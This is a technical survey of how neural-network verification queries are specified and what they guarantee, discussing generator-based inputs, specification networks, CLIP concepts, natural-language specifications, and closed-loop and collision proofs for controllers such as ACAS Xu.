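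The distance is a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof that covers it in both directions spans 0.02 millimetres, so one metre of travel along a single line needs 50,000 proofs. At the benchmark's average time limit of about three and a half minutes per proof, they could take up to four months. A full turn about one axis needs 720,000 proofs. If a robot moves at half a metre per second and takes 30 pictures per second, its camera travels 17 millimetres between pictures, over 800 times the span of one proof, so in practice each proof covers only a robot that is standing still.

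Geometric methods can do better than these ranges suggest. The benchmark's query bounds each pixel only by its lowest and highest values during the motion. This turns a set that depends on one number into a box with 5,376 dimensions, and it lets back in the mixed images that the methods for rotation exclude. A format that kept the camera's position as the input might allow larger motions, but the verifier would need tight bounds on the calculation that turns points into pixels.

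### Images from a trained generator

For many scenes, nobody has a formula or a detailed scan. Girard-Satabin and colleagues wanted to use a simulator as g, but it is hard to bound the outputs of programs that render realistic images. A trained image generator is a neural network, so a verifier can analyze it the same way as the network that receives its images.

Sydney Katz, Corso, Strong and Kochenderfer used this idea in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Their controller f steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The generator g takes four numbers and produces an image:

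- p, the aircraft's distance from the centre line
- θ, the angle between its heading and the centre line
- z₁ and z₂, two latent variables, which have no assigned meaning and stand for everything else that can change the picture

The generator comes from a conditional generative adversarial network, or cGAN. This type of training sets two networks against each other. The generator produces images for given conditions, here a position and a heading, while a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Joining g to f gives a network that turns four numbers into a steering command, and the query is

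for all p, θ, z₁ and z₂ in their ranges, Q(p, θ, f(g(p, θ, z₁, z₂)))

The position and heading are now inputs, so Q can require, for example, that an aircraft well to the left of the centre line steers right. This requirement is much closer to what an engineer wants than a statement about pixels. LinearizeNN, the benchmark that compares a taxiing controller with linear formulas, uses this joined network and lets both latent variables range from −0.8 to 0.8.

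A proof of the query covers every image that the generator produces within these ranges, but the engineer cares about every image that the camera could take at the same positions and headings. The proof also covers those camera images if, for each one, some choice of z₁ and z₂ makes the generator produce it.

Taken literally, this assumption is almost certainly false. At a fixed position and heading, only two numbers are left to vary, while camera noise changes every pixel separately. It would be enough to make the weaker assumption that every camera image differs from some generated image by at most δ in any pixel. The engineer would then have to prove the property for every generated image and every change to it of up to δ per pixel. This brings back one input per pixel, which makes verification harder. It also works only if δ is small. If the training images contain no puddles, the generator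 may never produce one, and an image of a taxiway with a puddle could differ greatly from every generated image.

The generator can also produce images that no camera would take, so the property may fail only on an unrealistic image, and the engineer has to decide whether to trust the counterexample. Even a proof that holds for every real image covers only one command at a time, while whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway depends on the whole run.

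Another competition benchmark, named cGAN, checks the generator in one respect. Its generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead at a requested distance, and four other inputs control the surroundings. A discriminator then estimates the distance from the image. The queries require that for any requested distance in a small range, the estimate stays in a slightly larger range around the same centre. A proof shows that the two networks are consistent about distance on all the images covered by the query. But the networks were trained together, so they may share a mistake, and the proof does not cover real views that the generator never draws.

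Testing for missing views requires taking camera images that weren't used in training, searching for the generator inputs that best reproduce each one, and measuring the remaining difference. The competition's generator benchmarks don't include this test, because all their queries start from the generator's inputs. The test would also cover only the images someone had collected, so it could show that a generator misses puddles but not that it misses nothing else.

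The distribution-shift benchmark is an easier case. Its generator takes an MNIST digit and a few latent variables and returns a distorted digit, which a classifier must still recognise. The query fixes the digit and lets the latent variables range over a region around a mean that a third network computes. The distortion is a shear, which slides each row of pixels sideways in proportion to its height. Cohen and colleagues handle shears with an exact formula, so anyone could compare the generator's output with the true sheared digits. Learned generators are meant for changes that have no such formula, where this comparison isn't possible.

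### Boxes around reworded sentences

Text classifiers usually receive a sentence as a list of numbers, its embedding. A separate network computes the embedding, and its training tends to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Casadio, Komendantskaya, Arnaboldi and Dinkar reviewed earlier work on verifying such classifiers and found that it most often used film reviews as test material. They proposed the safeNLP benchmark to add cases where mistakes matter more. One of its two classifiers recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and the other concerns medical questions.

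As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the input sets come about in four steps:

1. Start with a sentence from the positive class, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. Produce variants with the same meaning, by changing characters and words and by having Vicuna, a language model, rephrase the whole sentence.
3. Turn each variant into a vector of 30 numbers, using a network called Sentence-BERT.
4. For each of the 30 numbers, take the smallest and the largest value among the variants. These ranges form the box.

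The verifier has to prove that the classifier assigns the positive label to every point in the box. The classifiers have only 128 ReLU units, and each of the 1,080 queries has a 20-second limit.

These boxes fit the data better than a cube of fixed size around one sentence. There are finitely many sentences of a given length, so their embeddings are separate points with empty space between them. A small cube may contain no sentence except the one at its centre, in which case a proof about the cube covers no more sentences than a single test. A safeNLP box contains at least the variants that define it. But most points in it still correspond to no sentence, and a counterexample may be one of them. There is no simple way to turn an arbitrary vector back into words, so an engineer often can't tell whether the counterexample matters.

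A box can also contain the embeddings of sentences with a different meaning. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers and three variants of a sentence had the embeddings (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). They lie on a line, but the smallest box around them also includes (0.9, 0.9), which is far from all three. With 30 numbers, if the embeddings of all sentences with the same meaning filled a ball, the ball would take up only about one 50-trillionth of the smallest box around it. Real embeddings needn't form a ball, but the calculation shows how much of a box other sentences could occupy.

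If "Do you like robots?" fell inside the box for "Are you a robot?", a proof would guarantee that the classifier gives both questions the same label. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with digits whose meaning changed inside a proven region. Casadio and colleagues may have made the problem worse by training the classifiers to give the positive label throughout these boxes. Step 2 can also cause errors, since Vicuna may change a sentence's meaning while rephrasing it, and the box then stretches to include the result.

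The proof covers the small classifier but not Sentence-BERT, so it applies to a new sentence only if the sentence's embedding falls inside a proven box. This is easy to check for a given sentence, so one can test the boxes by counting how many new rewordings fall inside them and how many sentences from the other class do. Enlarging a box can capture more rewordings, but it can also capture more sentences from the other class.

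## Specifications that rely on other networks or on natural language

If nobody can write a formula for "contains a stop sign", a second trained network can take the formula's place. Xie and colleagues call it a specification network. In their example, f turns camera images into driving commands, and a specification network h outputs "yes" if it detects a stop sign in the image and "no" otherwise. The property is

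for all x, if h(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

Both networks receive the same image x. The property covers every image for which h outputs "yes", so the engineer doesn't have to choose a photograph, a radius or a range of angles.

### Joining the two networks

Suppose that each network gives every possible answer a score, and the highest score decides. An image violates the property if

h_yes(x) ≥ h_no(x)

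and at least one other command scores as high as "decelerate":

f_left(x) ≥ f_decelerate(x), or f_right(x) ≥ f_decelerate(x), or f_accelerate(x) ≥ f_decelerate(x)

These are linear inequalities on outputs, which verifiers accept. A larger network can pass the same x to both f and h and output all six scores. The verifier then runs three searches, one for each of the other commands. If none can succeed, the property holds.

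Xie and colleagues built a tool, NSV, that encodes both networks as one set of constraints for the verifier Marabou. Marabou accepted only one network per query, so they extended its input language and its reports, but the search needed no substantial change. VNN-LIB 2.0 now also allows queries with more than one network.

They tested NSV on MNIST digits and on ten classes of German traffic signs, with a limit of 30 minutes for each of 2,200 tasks:

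| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If h assigns an image to a class, f does too | One timeout, otherwise counterexamples | Proved every time |
| For images that resemble the training data, f's answer has high confidence | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| f and another network give nearly the same outputs | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

The only proofs are the 50 for traffic signs in the top row (ten classes, with five pairs of networks each). Xie and colleagues hadn't trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties, which explains most of the counterexamples. They suspect that the proofs succeeded because they had shrunk the signs to 16 by 16 pixels. But they don't report how accurate their specification networks were, and an h that never outputs "yes" would also make the property true, whatever f does. One photograph per class for which h outputs "yes"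 would rule this out.

The property in the middle row uses a different kind of specification network, an autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its input and usually reproduces unfamiliar inputs badly. The property therefore applies only to images that differ from their reproduction by at most ε. Without this condition, the counterexamples Xie and colleagues found were often random noise, and none looked like a digit. They consider the counterexamples found with the condition much more meaningful.

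Their formula for this property is weaker than their description of it in words. The description requires f to classify such images correctly and with high confidence, but the formula only requires high confidence whenever f outputs a given class, so a confident misclassification satisfies it.

In the traffic-sign proofs, f had 36 ReLU units and h had 15. A network that reliably finds stop signs in full-size camera images would have to be far larger, and each of its units would add to the verifier's computation. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) argues that solver-based methods like this one can't handle large inputs and networks, and uses relaxations instead.

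### When the specification network is wrong

A proof about f and h is a proof about stop signs only where h is right. The table shows what can happen with a single image:

| Image | Output of h | Output of f | Effect on the proof | Effect on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | Yes | Accelerate | Counterexample | The car fails to stop |
| Stop sign | No | Accelerate | None | The car fails to stop |
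| Red advertisement | Yes | Accelerate | Counterexample | The car is right to drive on |
| Red advertisement | Yes | Decelerate | None | The car brakes for no reason |

If a stop sign is half covered with stickers and h outputs "no" for it, the condition "h(x) = yes" is false, so the image satisfies the property whatever f outputs. The verifier can therefore correctly prove the property for all images even if the car drives past this sign.

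h might output "yes" for a round red advertisement on the back of a bus. If f outputs "accelerate" for the same image, the verifier reports a counterexample even though f is right. A single such image anywhere in the input space would refute the property, and that space includes every possible pattern of noise. A developer could remove the counterexample by training f to brake for the advertisement as well, which might let the proof succeed but would make the car worse.

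A successful proof does limit how often f can fail. Every stop sign for which f doesn't brake must be one that h misses, since otherwise it would be a counterexample. So if h misses one in 1,000 of the stop signs that the car meets, f fails to brake for at most one in 1,000. This is true even if both networks make the same mistakes.

However, measuring h's miss rate requires labelled photographs of stop signs, and running f on the same photographs would measure f's failures directly. The proof is more useful if h has had much more testing than f can get, for example because many manufacturers use the same h or because one manufacturer retrains f every month. Xie and colleagues suggest that public repositories, regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply specification networks. Even then, a miss rate measured on ordinary photographs wouldn't apply to deliberately altered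 signs.

They also advise training h on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture. If the two networks make different mistakes, more of f's mistakes will show up as counterexamples. But both datasets can lack the same cases, such as signs covered in snow, and then both networks may miss them.

### Recognisers that use the network's own late layers

In 2020, Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, applied a similar idea to a much larger network, which Audi had developed. It computes the next point and direction for a car to follow from a camera image. One property they wanted was that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Their method has three steps:

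1. Run labelled images through the network f and record the values in a layer close to the output.
2. Train a small recogniser h to decide from these values whether the road bends to the right.
3. Verify h together with the layers of f that follow, and leave out all the earlier layers.

The third step needs a set of possible values for the recorded layer. Calculating this set from the full range of every pixel made it so large that verification always produced counterexamples, such as images without texture, which experts rejected. Cheng and colleagues therefore limited each unit to the range between its lowest and highest values over the training images. If a unit's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof covers only that range, so a monitor in the car must warn whenever the unit's value leaves it. These ranges were often still too loose, so the researchers sometimes also limited the difference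 between the values of neighbouring units.

Using data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved only that the network avoids the gross error of suggesting steering far left when the recogniser reports a bend to the right. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight on in the same situation, and they suspect that the cause was a flaw in the network itself.

The proof assumes that the recogniser is right about every image. Cheng and colleagues also consider a recogniser that makes mistakes. They write γ for the probability that an image shows a bend but the recogniser misses it, and conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that f behaves safely on any bends in the training data that the recogniser misses. But γ is a share of all images, so it can be small just because bends are rare. Suppose 2% of images show a sharp bend and the recogniser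 misses half of them. Then γ is 1% and the stated probability is 99%, although the proof covers only half of the bends.

Xie and colleagues advise keeping the two networks independent, but that is impossible here because the recogniser works with values that f has computed. If the early layers of f compute the same values for a bend and a straight road, no recogniser can tell them apart. When Cheng and colleagues tried to recognise vehicles in the neighbouring lanes, their recognisers did little better than chance, probably because this information wasn't needed for f's output and was lost before the late layers.

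The same thing could happen with stop signs. If f ignored them completely, its late layers might contain no information about them, and the method would offer no way to state the property for the network that most needs checking. The failure to train a recogniser would at least be a warning of this problem.

### Concepts from captions

Training a recogniser takes labelled images for every concept. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image or a text into a vector of 512 numbers, and its training makes the vectors for an image and its caption point in similar directions. To define "metallic", Mangal and colleagues average the vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" to get a direction q. An image counts as more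 metallic the more closely its vector aligns with q.

Their specifications compare two concepts. For example, whenever a network labels an image "truck", wheels should be more strongly present in it than ears. The network they checked, a ResNet18, sorts photographs into ten classes. Its last layer receives 512 numbers w, and they fitted a linear formula z = Mw + d that translates w into CLIP's numbers. The strength of a concept is the cosine of the angle between z and q:

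strength = (z · q) / (‖z‖ ‖q‖)

The lengths ‖z‖ and ‖q‖ make this nonlinear in z, but ‖z‖ is the same for both concepts and cancels in a comparison. "More wheels than ears" then becomes

z · q_wheels / ‖q_wheels‖ > z · q_ears / ‖q_ears‖

The lengths of the q's are constants, so this is a linear inequality in w. The last layer of the ResNet18 is also linear, so the query contains no ReLU. A solver can answer it in at most a few seconds, even though the full network is far too large for most verifiers.

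The proof covers boxes of values for w, not the earlier layers. When a box enclosed the values for all images that the network labels "truck", the solver found violations. Smaller boxes had smaller violations. Three boxes had none, but each of those contained only one input. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like local robustness, and that noise in the boxes often caused the violations.

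They state that their proofs are sound only for the meaning that CLIP and the translation give to each concept. To test that meaning, they counted how often the expected comparisons hold on labelled photographs. For trucks the rates were consistently high, except in comparisons that involve text. The translation is less reliable for images that the ResNet18 gets wrong. In one case, the ResNet18 labelled a plane as a ship. CLIP recognised the plane when it processed the photograph itself, but the translation carried over the ResNet18's error. Concepts defined this way can therefore share the network's mistakes, as Cheng and colleagues' recognisers can.

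A comparison is also weaker than a statement about what is in the picture. A photograph of an empty beach has some value for wheels and some value for ears, and one will be larger even though the photograph shows neither. To express that an image contains wheels, Mangal and colleagues require the value for "wheels" to be larger than the value for each concept on a list of irrelevant ones. The beach photograph could also meet this requirement by accident.

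### From an English sentence to a query

All these methods still need someone who can write the property in a formal language. *AutoSpec* (2024), which presents a system that generates specifications automatically, describes writing them by hand as laborious and prone to error. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, let the user write an ordinary sentence instead, such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." The system then processes one photograph at a time:

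1. A language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the operation ("occlude") from the sentence.
2. A detector called Grounding DINO, which accepts descriptions in words, draws a rectangle around the object in the photograph.
3. The user can approve or reject the rectangle. If the user rejects it, the system returns "unknown".
4. A program writes a robustness query, which requires the network's label to stay the same for every permitted change inside the rectangle.
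5. An ordinary verifier decides the query.

The detector finishes before the verifier starts, so the query contains only the network under test and a set of pixel changes. A specification network the size of Grounding DINO would make verification infeasible. Without one, the query is no harder than other robustness queries, but each proof covers only one photograph.

The instructions for the language model allow nine operations on images: remove, add noise, increase or decrease brightness, increase or decrease contrast, rotate, enlarge and shrink. The model has to map every sentence to one of them. In an example from the instructions, a sentence about cars that "are not clear" becomes "add noise". The output includes the object and the operation but not the amount, so another part of the system has to set how much noise the query allows.

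Elboher and colleagues also describe a version for sound. In their example, a network should still detect a siren when drilling noise gets louder. They didn't build the part that would find the drilling in a recording.

They tested the rest on bird photographs and on a table of German credit applicants, and judged the results by hand. GPT 5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash identified the right object or attribute in 85% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and settings, and the right operation in 95% to 100%. Finding the object in the photograph was much harder:

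| Description given to the detector | Confidence thresholds | Correct regions |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Low | 55% |
| Detailed | High | 23% |
| Object name only | Low | 55% |
| Object name only | High | 38% |
| At least one of the four settings correct | | 83% |

The 83% figure counts a photograph as a success if any of the four settings produces the right rectangle. The four rectangles might surround the beak, the whole head, a wing and a branch. A working system has to pass one of them to the verifier, and it has no way to tell which one is right. The people who scored the experiment could tell by looking at the picture. An automatic system would need a selector that never chose wrongly to reach 83%, and with a fixed setting it reaches 55%.

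A system could also verify all four regions and accept only if every proof succeeds. The four would include the right region for 83% of the photographs. But a change to the wing or the whole head might well alter the label, and the user never asked for robustness to that, so the system would raise false alarms on many correct answers.

### What the final query guarantees

Elboher and colleagues write that their framework keeps both soundness and completeness. This is true of the last step, because the verifier is unchanged. But no step proves that the query matches the natural-language sentence, and their examples show how the two can differ.

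The sentence about the beak requires the network to classify the bird correctly, but the query requires only that the label stay the same when something covers the beak. The bird classifier in the experiments is correct 74.58% of the time, so for about a quarter of the photographs, a proof would only show that the network keeps the same wrong label.

Their credit example is "The credit decision should not change for applicants younger than 50." It looks easier, because age is one of the network's inputs. Take an applicant aged 35. According to Elboher and colleagues, the query should let the age take other values up to 50 and require the same decision:

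for all ages a ≤ 50, f(applicant with age a) = f(applicant)

But "younger than 50" can also describe whom the rule protects. In that case, the applicant must be younger than 50, and the decision must stay the same for any other age:

if the applicant is younger than 50, then for all ages a, f(applicant with age a) = f(applicant)

Suppose the network approves this loan for any age up to 55 and refuses it above that. A verifier would prove the query that covers ages up to 50, but it would find a counterexample, such as age 56, to the query that covers all ages. Both results would be correct, and only the person who wrote the sentence can say which query they meant.

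The condition a ≤ 50 also includes people who are exactly 50, allows negative ages unless another limit excludes them, and doesn't check the original applicant's age. If the applicant is 62, the query compares the refusal at 62 with the approval at 50 and reports a violation, although the sentence isn't about 62-year-olds.

The high parsing scores don't show that the system handles such details. For the credit data, the instructions ask the language model only for an attribute and one of three actions: increase, decrease or change. A correct answer to the example would be "age, change", which omits the number 50.

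The same uncertainty arises when language models write specifications for ordinary programs. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that when verification fails, it is often unclear whether the specification is wrong or the prover is too weak. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) keeps the specifications in English and gives them to a language model that looks for memory errors. This reduced missed errors from 301 to 216, but the paper recommends such specifications as a practical aid, not as a substitute for formal ones.

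### Checking the translation

The approval step in Elboher and colleagues' system catches many errors, because a person can see at once that a rectangle is around a wing and not the beak. With a careful user, the 45% of cases in which the best setting fails would end as "unknown" instead of as proofs about the wrong region. But the user has to look at every photograph, which at ten seconds each would take about 33 hours for the 11,788 in the bird dataset.

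The user also approves only the region, and the picture of the rectangle looks the same whether the query requires a correct label or an unchanged one. A concrete question about the credit rule, such as whether the decision would be allowed to change if this 35-year-old were 60, would reveal more.

Better detectors would improve the regions, but no detector can determine what "younger than 50" refers to. Elboher and colleagues plan to replace rectangles, which include some background, with exact outlines. Their system can also adopt new language and vision models as they appear.

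*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks a language model's translation of an English sentence into a logical formula. A hand-built English grammar derives the sentence's possible meanings without a language model, and a program converts them into formulas. A solver then tests whether the language model's formula is logically equivalent to one of these. For example, "Every student read a book" has two meanings, because the students may have read different books or all the same one, and FOL-Proof accepts a formula for either.

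It has four possible results. It certifies a formula that matches a meaning of the sentence, and rejects one if it has searched all the meanings it supports without finding a match. It reports malformed formulas, and it abstains if it can't finish the search or doesn't support the sentence.

To test FOL-Proof, Clark and Katz built 2,000 pairs of long sentences and formulas. Half of the formulas were correct, and the others each contained one error, such as a missing negation. FOL-Proof judged all 2,000 pairs correctly. The best language-model judge got 74.4% right, accepting nearly all the correct formulas but also about half of the wrong ones. The models were small, with at most about seven billion parameters, so a larger one might do better.

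This accuracy requires frequent abstention. On three standard sets of reasoning problems, Clark and Katz let a solver answer a question only if FOL-Proof had certified every sentence in it. Every answer was correct, but the solver answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions.

A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the formula means what the writer intended. In five of the language models' translations of the 2,000-sentence set, FOL-Proof accepted a reading that the grammar allows but that people would rarely choose, treating a sentence like "Some cars do not stop" as if it meant "No car stops". If the grammar supported the credit sentence, FOL-Proof might likewise certify both versions of the rule.

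So far, FOL-Proof covers a restricted form of English and a logic without functions or equality. This logic can't directly express a robustness query, because f(x′) = f(x) contains both. It also treats "stop sign" as a name without a definition. An engineer with a certified formula would still need a detector or a specification network to connect that name to pixels.

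## From a proved network to a safe system

A verification query covers one evaluation of one network, but a network that controls a car runs many times a second. Whether the car stays on the road also depends on its sensors, the code around the network and how the car moves. A proof that the car stays on the road has to include all of these.

### A proof in three steps

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, divide such a proof into three steps. A function e converts meaningful quantities, such as metres, into the inputs of the network f, and a function u converts the network's outputs back. The rest of the program, with any model of its surroundings, is s. The steps are:

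1. The network f has a property Ξ, stated in terms of its own input and output numbers.
2. If a network has property Ξ, then the same network with e and u attached has a property Φ, stated in meaningful quantities.
3. If the component inside the program s has property Φ, the whole program meets its requirement Ψ.

A verifier can do step 1. Step 3 suits a proof assistant, a program that checks every line of a proof written by a person. Step 2 suits neither tool, because verifiers can't reason about arbitrary conversion code, and in a proof assistant somebody would have to write out a property of what may be tens of thousands of unlabelled numbers. Daggitt and colleagues call this lack of a practical method for step 2 the embedding gap.

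The yes/no input that Cordeiro and colleagues use as an example shows how the gap can prevent a verifier from proving a property that holds for every input that can occur. A query usually lets the input's value x range from 0 to 1, since requiring exactly "x = 0 or x = 1" for every such input would make verification take much more computation. A proof over this range also covers 0 and 1. But suppose the network's output is 0 at both ends of the range and rises to 1 in the middle. A verifier asked to prove that the output stays below 0.5 will return a counterexample such as x = 0.5, even though that value means neither "yes" nor "no" and the property holds for both.

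### A car in a cross-wind

Daggitt and colleagues carried out all three steps for a car on a straight, 6-metre-wide road in a crosswind. At each time step, a sensor measures how far the car is from the centre line, and a small network uses this reading, x, and the previous one, y, to change the car's sideways speed. The car must stay on the road, provided that the wind speed never changes by more than 1 per time step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres.

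The property Φ of the controller c is

if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

It mentions neither the road nor the wind, but a short calculation shows why it is enough. Let p be the car's current position and q its previous one. If the steering and the wind stayed the same, the car would move as far again as it did in the last step and arrive at 2p − q. With a correction c and a change d in the wind, its next position is

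2p − q + c + d

The property keeps c within 1.25 of y − 2x. With a perfect sensor, this would cancel 2p − q and leave at most 1.25 plus the change in the wind. A sensor error in x counts twice and an error in y counts once, so the distance from the centre line is less than

1.25 + 1 + 2(0.25) + 0.25 = 3

The edge of the road is 3 metres from the centre line, so the car is still on the road. The next reading is at most 3.25, so the property applies again. Daggitt and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Agda that the car stays on the road through any sequence of permitted wind changes and sensor errors.

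The verifier's part is to show that the trained network satisfies the property. The network's inputs, a and b, are the two readings rescaled from between −4 and 4 to between 0 and 1, so the limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. The condition for a counterexample becomes

c + 16a − 8b ≥ 5.25, or c + 16a − 8b ≤ 2.75

An expert on cars could check the specification in metres but would struggle with the rescaled version. The tool Vehicle takes the version in metres together with the rescaling formula, and generates a query for each of the two inequalities. The verifier Marabou searches for solutions, and if it finds one, Vehicle converts it back into metres. Vehicle also produces the Agda version of the property, and a penalty that developers can use in training to push the network towards satisfying it. Without Vehicle, somebody would have to write the specification three times and judge informally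 whether the versions agree.

Agda accepts the verifier's result from Vehicle without checking it, because the largest networks verified entirely inside a proof assistant have a few hundred units. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file, and Agda rejects the proof if the file has changed, for example after retraining. Daggitt and colleagues have proved that the translation into queries is correct, but they haven't proved this for the translation into Agda. A bug in Marabou could also make the final proof wrong, and SoundnessBench has exposed one.

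Daggitt and colleagues call the example a "toy scenario", chosen because it fits in a paper. A real car moves in more complicated ways, and its controller also has to reach a destination and avoid obstacles. The example doesn't need a network, since the formula c = y − 2x satisfies the property exactly. The proof also requires someone to find Φ, which was possible here because the car's motion is simple.

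### Following the loop through time

Without such a property, a tool can compute where the system might go. A controller and the physical system it acts on form a closed loop, in which each new state becomes the controller's next input. The analysis goes around this loop:

1. Start with a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds.
2. Compute bounds on the commands that the network can give for these states.
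3. Use the equations of motion to bound the states that the system can reach before the next command.
4. Take the result as the new set, and repeat until the time limit.

If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that length of time. But each set is usually larger than necessary, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. Suppose the state is a number x between −1 and 1, the command is −0.5x, and the next state is their sum, 0.5x. The true range then halves at every step. A tool that bounds x and the command separately gets a command between −0.5 and 0.5 and a next state between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, its range is about −58 to 58, while the true range is about −0.001 to 0.001.

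Better tools track how the command depends on the state, so the two terms mostly cancel. They must still approximate curved motion and ReLUs that could be either active or inactive, and each approximation enlarges the set slightly. Splitting the starting set into pieces reduces the error, but each piece needs its own analysis.

The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares tools for this task. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, which had twelve benchmarks and four participating tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach). The table gives the time each tool took to find a proof on some of the benchmarks. A dash means the tool reported no result.

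| Benchmark | Requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead brakes | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | Reach a given height and stay near it | 33 s | 58 min | – | Unknown |
| Robot, ordinary training | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal | 412 s | 135 s | – | No proof |
| Robot, robust training | The same | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
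| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit that falls as the target gets closer | Unknown | – | – | Unknown |

The way a controller is trained can affect how quickly it can be verified. In the two robot rows, CORA verified the second controller, which learned from whole sets of states instead of single ones, about 180 times as fast as the first. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide.

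No tool has yet solved the docking benchmark. Simulated docking trajectories look stable, but CORA's computed set of reachable states "explodes over time", and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. Another hard case is balancing a pole on a cart, where the controller makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in ten seconds. CORA verified this benchmark only after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original starting states.

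The cruise-control result comes close to the distance formula for emergency braking that Seshia and colleagues gave in 2018. The distance must stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 times the car's own speed in metres per second. But the proof covers only one braking manoeuvre, which starts with a gap of 79 to 100 metres and the car travelling at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. A car that starts 70 metres behind the car ahead would need another proof. The network also receives the distance as a number, so the proof does not cover how the car measures it.

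A proof also depends on the model of the loop. Three of the tools proved the requirement for a pendulum whose controller acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only analyse controllers that react continuously, and it found a violation. The results are consistent because they concern different systems, but an engineer who picked the wrong model would misjudge whether the real system meets the requirement.

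All the controllers are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and twelve inputs. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same set of solved cases. The main progress was in speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Whether the aircraft collide

The ACAS Xu properties that verifiers usually check concern single decisions, but the system is meant to prevent collisions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that it does. They assumed conditions that favour the system: exact sensors, an aircraft that obeys each advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. An encounter starts with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart. It ends in a near collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally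 with no vertical separation.

Their method avoids approximating the networks. It first changes the system so that it rounds positions, speeds and angles to a grid before running a network. This leaves finitely many possible inputs, and the program can find the advisory for each by running the network. The search then goes backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible near collisions into small pieces.
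2. For each piece, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which the network really gives the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which rules out this piece, or until the aircraft are far enough apart to be at the start of an encounter.

A grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees gave 1,267,200 pieces. The program usually found a collision within a minute. Because rounding changes the system, Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks and no rounding, and these also ended in near collisions.

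In one encounter, the system's own aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system orders a turn back into it. This is compatible with the proofs of Property 3, which only forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" in certain encounters. In another, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle to the intruder wraps around from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. Verifying a property of single decisions can't reveal such a switch because the property covers only one advisory at a time.

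Random simulation finds some of these failures, but not reliably. It produced an average of about 17 near collisions per 1.5 million encounters when the aircraft flew at the same height, but only about one in 21 million when the height difference was changing. The simulations also missed the failures that the backward search found at more extreme speeds.

Bak and Tran proved the system safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million pieces. But it holds only for the system with rounding, and the original networks had a near collision at 964 feet per second. An engineer could build the rounding into the real system, which Bak and Tran expect to reduce its performance slightly. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that approach each other at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide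 danger zone in less than half a second, so they might pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

A formula about a closed loop can fail to capture the real requirement, just as a query about a single decision can. ARCH-COMP includes VerticalCAS, a related system that tells a pilot to climb or descend. The benchmark defines a near collision as less than 100 feet of vertical separation and less than 500 feet of horizontal separation. But the formula that the tools check requires only that vertical separation stay above 100 feet for ten seconds, starting when the aircraft are 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation. CORA and CROWN-Reach each found violations in five of eight cases. None of these violations is a near collision under the benchmark's definition, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from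 losing horizontal separation.

The formula also requires safety for every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the tools used a fixed rule for choosing it, such as always taking the middle value. Their proofs therefore cover only pilots who follow that rule.

### Certificates for all future time

The closed-loop analyses in ARCH-COMP cover between 0.4 and 40 seconds. To prove safety without a time limit, one can look for a function B that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

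- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
- B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
- If B is at most 0 in one state, it is also at most 0 in the next.

A system that starts with B at or below 0 therefore stays there and never reaches an unsafe state. For example, if a system's state halves at every step and states beyond 2 in either direction are unsafe, B(x) = |x| − 1 meets all three conditions, since |x| ≤ 1 implies |0.5x| ≤ 1. Checking a single step proves the system safe forever, whereas the separate ranges had grown to 58 after ten steps.

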